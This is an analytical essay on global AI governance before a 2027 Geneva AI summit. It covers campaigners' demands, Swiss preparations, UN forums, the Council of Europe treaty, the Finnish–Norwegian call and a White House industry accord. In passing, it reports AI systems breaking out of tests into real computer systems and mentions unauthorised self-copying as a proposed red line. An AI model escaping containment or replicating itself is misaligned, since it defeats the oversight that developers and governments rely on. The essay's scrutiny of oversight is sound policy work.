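Campaigners on catastrophic risk want governments to agree on things that no AI developer or user may do. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former politicians, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on such limits by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. These red lines would be stricter than the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, because they would ban things outright and companies couldn't change them. The deadline is almost six months before the Geneva summit opens.

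Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament's lower house, the National Council, makes a similar demand in the column *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026). He calls for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy, systemically important banks, and chemical and biological hazards. He also wants standards and independent testing, since manufacturers still largely check their own models. He proposes that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity take on this work for AI, following the example of the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institution that analyses chemical and biological hazards.

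Andrey compares AI with banking, where a committee of central banks and supervisors sets the Basel standards and national authorities then put them into their own law. A similar arrangement for AI could begin without a treaty, but it would bind companies only where governments chose to adopt the rules.

### Where the two groups agree and conflict

Critics focused on present harms and those focused on catastrophe both reject self-assessment by companies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, signed the Bletchley statement alongside the Algorithmic Justice League. The examples accompanying the call for red lines included both mass surveillance and AI systems that copy themselves without permission, so a list of forbidden uses could serve both groups. Both would also benefit from a register of promises on any subject.

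Campaigners differ on what testers should examine. Andrey wants an institute whose measurements of AI models are recognised internationally, which suits questions such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The Bletchley signatories wanted tests in the places where people use AI, such as benefits offices and hospitals, because a model could pass every laboratory test and still do harm when a badly run agency relies on it. Governments could pay for both kinds of testing, but they are short of skilled staff. So far, the institutes that grew out of the summits have concentrated on testing the models themselves.

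The two groups also compete for time on the programme. Participants in the May workshop accepted that it should cover frontier risks, but they wanted equal urgency for biometric surveillance, the use of communities' data without consent, and data centres' use of energy and water. African participants asked for African data to be protected and for attention to gender equality throughout. Latin American participants wanted companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm they might cause and preventing it. A programme that covered all this properly in two days in Geneva would leave little time for extreme risks.

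Human rights were the workshop's top priority in every region, which could also conflict with the aims of people who fear catastrophe. They especially need the United States and China to agree to limits, and either government may be less willing to sign a text that is firm on human rights. The United States refused the Paris statement but accepted the New Delhi text, which did not mention human rights. A separate, narrow agreement on extreme risks might avoid the problem, but rights groups could reasonably suspect that governments would treat it as the important document.

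### The insiders' two-track plan

This is roughly what Velasco and colleagues proposed, with their core track on advanced AI and a broader second track on AI's public benefits and wider effects on society. The memo lists 16 possible members of the core track:

- **Europe:** the EU, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
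- **North America:** Canada and the United States
- **Middle East:** the United Arab Emirates

No African or Latin American country is on the list, and neither is Switzerland. Under these rules, only core members could bid to host, so Switzerland would have had to join the core group before offering to hold the 2027 summit.

Core members would choose each host two years ahead, rotating between regions where possible. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together as a "troika", and a committee of core members would maintain a plan covering several years. Smaller meetings between summits would check progress on earlier promises, which is close to what campaigners want. Under this system, France would have helped plan the Seoul summit and found it harder to forget the work on risk thresholds. But it could still have dropped the subject, because hosts would keep the final say over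 what their own summit produced.

The memo is inconsistent about the role of companies in the core track. One passage says they attend as observers, but another describes the track as a place where leading countries and major companies meet for "in-depth discussions and decision-making". Civil society has no named place in the core track. The memo also recommends that governments concentrate on this track if they want to issue political declarations. Campaigners would therefore have their discussions on one track while governments, with companies present, agreed any declaration on the other. Hickok and colleagues instead want "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together.

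Some present harms would also have no clear place in either track. A benefits agency's faulty software, for example, is neither advanced AI nor an opportunity. The second track might cover it as one of AI's wider effects, but the host alone would set that track's agenda.

Velasco and colleagues reasonably argue that a small group can agree on more, that companies know things about their systems that governments need, and that poorer countries already take part in larger forums that discuss AI in general. They also acknowledge that a selective group might seem elitist. But none of this explains why companies should observe the core track and campaigners should not. Observers have no vote, so giving a few places to trade unions, rights groups and independent scientists would not add to the number of governments that have to agree. Adding those places, along with a clear rule that companies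 don't take part in decisions, would remove much of what is objectionable about the plan. Without the observer places, the two tracks would make permanent the separation that campaigners complained of in New Delhi.

### Should campaigners attend at all?

A month before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh and colleagues asked, "Should we even engage?" and gave good reasons to stay away. Campaigns against the AI industry were most effective nationally, or locally in the case of data centres, and a summit could distract people from that work. Its organisation was opaque, its consultations often seemed to be for show, and its agenda changed with the wishes of governments and companies.

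They also saw some value in attending, because a summit's official theme gives critics something to argue with. The focus on future dangers at Bletchley led to a heated debate about existing harms. In Paris, where the theme was AI in the public interest, campaigners could argue that this aim would fail unless governments also dealt with the market power of the largest companies. But the writers acknowledged that most news coverage went to President Macron's boasts about French AI companies. They decided to engage critically and, with two partner organisations, launched a series of essays and conversations to question the summit's main ideas.

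A boycott would stop the host from presenting critics' attendance as approval, but governments may hardly notice it. When the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris, it made international news. If a rights group stayed away, a host could replace it with a university and still report a healthy number under "academia and civil society". A boycott would therefore need many well-known organisations to act together and publicly state a condition for their return. An early look at the draft declaration would be a sensible condition, since a host could grant it.

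Some campaigners organise their own events. Members of the Communications Workers' Union helped organise the Workers' AI Counter Summit in Dublin in response to the Irish government's business-dominated event of October 2026. The union had also secured half of a ten-minute slot at the official event, and having so little time to speak there helps explain why some of its members wanted a separate one.

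A counter-summit lets workers choose the subjects and speakers, and it can bring together people who will keep campaigning afterwards. But ministers can ignore it, and it has no power over the official text. Critics of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, already held one in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss AI and inequality, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026).

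A small local group with little money is probably right to stay at home. A trade union federation or an international rights organisation has more reason to go, because it can question ministers in person and has the staff to keep its other campaigns running. If it does go, it should probably ask for a role in the preparations, since a speaking slot in June will come too late to change much.

### What Switzerland has decided so far

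The Swiss Federal Council chose the direction of the 2027 Geneva AI Summit on 12 August 2026. Its *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust": AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Council hopes for "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the summit, which suggests more voluntary schemes. Its delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, will coordinate the preparations, approach senior participants and suggest possible outcomes. Gianotti ran CERN, an international laboratory, for ten years, but has no obvious background in labour or digital rights.

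Human rights have become less prominent in the plans for the summit. In November 2025, Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) reported that they would be one focus of the meeting, but neither of the two priorities announced in August mentions them. In July, however, the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, said that AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He was speaking for a coalition of about 40 countries that Switzerland chairs. Rösti also called for processes that genuinely include all groups, and said that Switzerland would emphasise participation by developing countries in 2027.

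Rösti gave a different emphasis to a Swiss audience in September. He said the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). This is very close to what Macron told investors in Paris. Rösti added that no country alone could settle the open questions about regulating AI.

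The government expects the main event to cost about six million Swiss francs, a budget that Netzwoche called rather small. Outside contributions will supplement public money, and the Federal Council says that they "will not influence" the summit's direction, agenda or political outcomes. This is the clearest answer any host has given to worries about conflicts of interest, but the August announcement did not name the sponsors, limit their contributions or specify who would check that the promise was kept. The illustrative fund for 100 travellers would take up about a fifteenth of the budget, so cost alone would be a poor reason to refuse such a fund.

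On 1 April 2026, officials helped to lead an early, invitation-only consultation in Zürich. The organisers also collected 55 written submissions online. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), the summary by GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, reports "clear frustration" with summits that produce principles but no implementation. Contributors wanted a few practical products, such as templates for auditing AI systems, and a credible way to follow up on them. They also wanted the organisers to be open about how they choose participants and use advice.

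These contributors were not all campaigners, and the summary doesn't claim to represent public opinion. Some wanted better incentives for investors, and the summary advises against turning Geneva into a universal treaty process. Switzerland could therefore follow much of the advice from its consultation without giving campaigners the binding rules they have asked for since 2023.

The preparatory "Road to Geneva" events are open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. Outside organisations can run them with official approval. *AI Sovereignty*, an announcement from C4DT, a digital trust centre at the Swiss university EPFL, lists one such event, a day-long conference in November on how countries can depend less on American and Chinese AI. But most of these events come after the government chose the theme, and the August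 announcement did not explain how the earlier consultations had shaped it.

Businesses may have a more direct way to influence the summit. digitalswitzerland's *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* says that the umbrella organisation is coordinating a national AI action plan, which is meant to be the central Swiss contribution to the summit. It describes the drafting as a public, participatory process, but lists those doing the work as "public, scientific and business actors", without mentioning civil society.

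| Demand | Swiss position by early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules and compulsory testing | Plans partnerships and joint initiatives | Not offered |
| Public register of promises | Wants more continuity between summits, but has announced no register | Undecided |
| Permanent office | Told the May workshop it was considering how to give the series a lasting structure | Undecided |
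| Seats in agenda-setting and drafting | Open consultations, but no formal seats | Partly met |
| Travel and visa support | Calls participation by the Global South a priority, but has announced no fund | Undecided |
| Rules on conflicts of interest | Promises that sponsors will have no influence, without saying who will check | Partly met |

Switzerland has not publicly rejected any of these demands, and it could still grant most of them before June. Successive hosts have started planning together, as Switzerland worked closely with India before taking over, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host the next summit, in 2028, but Hickok and colleagues noted in March 2026 that this was unconfirmed, and in May Swiss officials said only that the Emirates and Japan were interested in hosting future summits.

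The Swiss parliament may push the government further on testing and money. Members from every parliamentary group have submitted motions asking for a more ambitious summit and funding for it. Andrey, who supports the motions, wrote in late November that the government had hesitated but now recommended accepting them. If they pass, Switzerland could pay for an independent testing body at home even if the other governments in Geneva agree to nothing binding.

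## Would the United Nations or a treaty do better?

They would do better in some ways. The United Nations includes far more countries than the summits do, and a treaty can create legal duties, which no summit declaration has done. But no worldwide body can yet force a government or company to follow AI rules, and the forums with the most members have some of the weakest powers.

### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

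The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created the annual meeting by consensus in Resolution 79/325. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, describes it as the first universal forum with a General Assembly mandate where governments and others can discuss AI governance. The more than 4,200 participants came from nearly 170 states and included company representatives, academics and campaigners. The next session is in New York in May 2027, a month before the AI summit in Geneva.

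The Dialogue's mandate is limited to discussing non-military AI, so it cannot pass rules, inspect companies or judge whether a state has kept a promise. The reported results of its first session were correspondingly general. Participants called for an inclusive, beneficial and collaborative system of governance and for a shift from abstract ethics to implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Campaigners have heard very similar language at the summits.

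Governments also disagreed about what the Dialogue was for. EJIL: Talk! reports that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in international human rights law. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, nor did Türkiye or Japan mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found little in any of the statements about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace. In its view, wider access to the technology was the only common theme that might produce real commitments.

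This is awkward for campaigners who want a larger role for the Global Majority. At the online workshop to prepare for the next summit, participants from every region put human rights first, but many of their governments left human rights out in Geneva. Wide membership gives those governments a voice, but they may not use it to represent their own civil society.

Campaigners could speak to governments directly. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network with members in more than 60 countries, gave a keynote during the high-level governmental segment, published as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (Chima, 2026). This was better access than campaigners had at the leaders' day in New Delhi. But Chima felt "a bit uneasy" about the meeting, because people who were still trying to get internet governance right now faced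 "tremendous pressure to leapfrog" into designing institutions for AI. Chima wanted governments to learn from existing UN processes on digital policy, and reminded them that the development of AI "is not inevitable". Amba Kak had made the same point at Bletchley three years earlier.

### The UN's scientific panel

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their findings should be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The panel finished its first report in three months and presented it at the Dialogue, warning that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

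One of the panel's two chairs is Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the scientific report that the summits commissioned. The other is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. In interviews carried by Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users. Ressa was more worried about lies spreading on social media, and said that people who can't tell fact from fiction "cannot have a democracy". Between them, the chairs represent the two main concerns about AI, which most summits have not done.

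The UN panel's work overlaps a good deal with the summits' report, but the panel's position is more secure because it answers to the General Assembly, while the report depends heavily on British and Canadian support. Neither the panel nor the report can make governments act on its findings. Ressa said that the UN was the body that could deal with AI, but asked whether its member states would move.

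### Complaints about AI for Good

UN sponsorship does not keep companies from dominating an event. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has run a conference called AI for Good since 2017. Alanoca and Okolo write that the conference has suffered from corporate capture and that almost half of its speakers in 2025 came from technology companies.

They also say the organisers censored Abeba Birhane, who later led the study of regulatory capture in the news. Birhane says the organisers asked for changes to the slides shortly before the 2025 keynote, including cuts to material about Gaza and about allegations that Meta had downloaded pirated data.

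AI for Good is mainly a conference and exhibition, so a large share of company speakers doesn't show that companies wrote any rules. The share is also well below the 82% at the Irish government's Dublin event. The treatment of Birhane is the more serious complaint, and it happened even though nearly every country belongs to the ITU. Inviting critics does little to prevent one-sided discussion if organisers can edit their talks.

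### A binding treaty: the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, already has a treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, the United States, Israel and Norway were among those that signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China has not signed.

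Signing a treaty mostly signals that a state intends to join. The Council of Europe's AI convention binds a state only after that state ratifies it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It still lacked these at the end of 2025. The Biden administration signed it for the United States, but ratification looks very unlikely under President Trump, who opposes both global governance and new federal rules on AI.

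The convention is quite demanding about governments' own use of AI. A state that joins must assess the risks its systems pose to human rights, keep enough information for people to challenge decisions, and give them a way to obtain a remedy. It must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

The treaty is weakest on private companies. Its duties apply fully to a company only when it acts on behalf of a public authority. For a company's other activities, each state may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. A state could therefore regulate its AI developers more lightly than its welfare office. Rights groups had urged the negotiators to treat the public and private sectors equally. Some of these groups were observers on the negotiating committee, but a drafting group open only to states did much of the detailed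 work. Campaigners have criticised the summits for similar exclusion.

The convention is also less useful to people who fear a catastrophe. It does not cover national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on unreleased systems. A developer testing a dangerous model in its own laboratory might not be covered at all.

States that join the convention must report on what they have done within two years, and regularly after that, to a Conference of the Parties, where all members meet. Each must also have an independent national body to oversee compliance. The convention binds its members, but no international court or inspector enforces it, and states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Even so, the reporting requirement provides more follow-up than any summit declaration has had.

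### The call from Finland and Norway

The clearest recent proposal for an international AI body came from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. They published it on 21 September 2026, after several AI systems had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

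1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

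The third request would revive the work on thresholds that governments dropped after Seoul, and would make someone responsible for calling a meeting when a model crossed a threshold. But the leaders asked other governments only to explore the idea. The call doesn't specify who would verify anything, what a company would have to show, or what would happen if it refused.

There were 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, according to the Finnish press release (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later there were 21 countries and the European Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first supporters included Germany, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The original list did not include the United States or China, where most of the leading developers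 are based, or Switzerland, which will host the next summit.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, signed the call. Carolan reports that Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, promised that month to keep pursuing an international agreement on AI safety and security despite American resistance. A week after the call, President Trump said of cooperation with China, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Even so, the United States and China had just agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

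The call had its first visible result on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris. This declaration is separate from the statement at the 2025 Paris summit. Five of the call's 20 original countries signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway), as did France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

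Parts of the Paris Declaration are firmer than anything from the summits. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Developers commit to being able to shut down models they control, including during training. Everyone agrees to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

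By November, though, the proposed institution had almost been dropped. Leaders had wanted to explore creating one in September, but the November signatories recognised only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers would support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and none of the promises has a deadline. Nine companies signed alongside heads of government, but no union, rights group or research organisation did, as with the testing agreement at Bletchley.

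### The White House accord

Eight days after the Finnish and Norwegian call, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. News reports call it either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI, or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published the two pages on his social media site. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

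- **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop it from hacking into systems.
- **An internal team** checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor** or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

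The accord creates no legal duty. Its text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies understood that they had to police themselves. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump still opposed federal legislation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

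Reactions to the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI again split over self-regulation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it relied too heavily on self-policing, given the recent hacking incidents. The reporters noted that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness.

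The accord now has deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. A government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed the dates with the companies.

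The accord already has better follow-up than the summits. It names six companies, sets deadlines within weeks and has an official body that can ask what happened, which the Seoul commitments lacked. But each company picks its own auditor, the auditors report to the company's board, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet every December deadline by hiring an auditor and publishing a timetable.

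The accord is also entirely American. Other governments have no say in it, although their citizens use the same models. The president reached it with chief executives, and campaigners had no part in it. People worried about extreme risks may value its attention to weapons and hacking, but it offers almost nothing to trade unions and rights groups.

### What the climate conferences suggest

The UN climate conferences have most of what critics want for the AI summits, but campaigners accuse them, too, of weak enforcement and of letting lobbyists in. Governments agreed a framework treaty in 1992, which almost every country joined, and have since added further agreements. The conferences have a permanent secretariat in Bonn, countries report regularly, and thousands of outside organisations have observer status.

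Climate treaties show the limits of legal force. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for rich countries, and a committee could penalise a country that exceeded its limit by giving it a tighter one for the next period. Canada was on course to exceed its limit by a wide margin, and in 2011 it announced that it would withdraw. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires countries to submit a climate plan every five years, but each chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. The committee that oversees compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The Seoul commitments have a fairly similar design. A binding AI treaty could run into the same problem as Kyoto, because a state that fears losing a technological race can withdraw or never join.

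The secretariat and its public register have worked better. New climate plans were due by 10 February 2025, and only about a dozen of nearly 200 parties met the deadline. Journalists could count the missing plans that same day because all the plans go into one public register. More than a hundred countries had submitted a plan by the November conference. Publicity was surely not the only reason, but there was no similar public count when the Seoul ministers' work on risk thresholds lapsed.

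Regular reporting helps as well, though it would be harder to copy for AI. Countries report their emissions in a common format, and technical experts review the figures. Outsiders can make their own estimates from fuel statistics and satellite measurements. But they cannot judge whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon without access to the developer's computers, where the evidence is kept. An AI reporting system would therefore need to give testers a right of access, or it would mostly collect companies' descriptions of themselves.

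Observer status in the UN climate process solves part of the participation problem. Once admitted, an organisation can apply for badges each year without depending on a new host's guest list. Observers belong to nine recognised groups, including trade unions, Indigenous peoples, women, young people and business. They can make statements and watch open sessions, though negotiators may still meet in private.

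The UN climate conferences admit industry as well as civil society. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, counted at least 1,773 fossil fuel lobbyists with access to the 2024 conference in Baku. Delegates have had to disclose their affiliations since 2023, which makes lobbyists easier to identify but does not keep them out. Companies face formal limits there that they do not face at the AI summits, because only governments negotiate and adopt the agreements. But countries never agreed on voting rules and decide by consensus, so a few oil producers can resist a text they dislike. The conferences first called for a transition away from fossil fuels in 2023, after nearly three decades of meetings.

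For AI, the features most worth borrowing are the small permanent office, the public register with dates, the common reporting format and lasting observer status. The summit countries could set these up by political agreement, without a full treaty. Universal membership and decisions by consensus would help less, and could make strict limits harder to agree on. Conflict-of-interest rules would have to be in place from the start, because the climate process shows that they are hard to add once an industry is used to attending.

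The table compares the alternatives with the summits on the four complaints.

| Forum or agreement | Binding force | Follow-up | Participation | Industry influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | None | No permanent office or register | Depends on each host | Companies meet leaders and sign some agreements |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | None | Yearly meeting and scientific reports, but no checks on compliance | Nearly 170 states; civil society spoke in the governmental segment | Companies take part; no evidence that they shaped the results |
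| AI for Good | None | None | Large public event | Almost half of speakers in 2025 came from technology companies |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Regular reports to other members; national oversight bodies | States decide; civil society could observe much of the negotiation | States may apply lighter measures to companies |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | None | Proposes a body that could enable verification | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | No company signatories |
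| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | None | Promises to publish findings, without a deadline | Nine governments and nine companies | Companies signed beside governments |
| White House accord | None ("morally binding") | Deadlines and a task force, but companies hire their own auditors | One government and six companies | Companies are parties to the accord |
| UN climate agreements | Binding duties to report and submit plans; targets mostly voluntary | Secretariat, public register and expert review | Almost all countries, with accredited observers | Many lobbyists attend, but only governments adopt texts |
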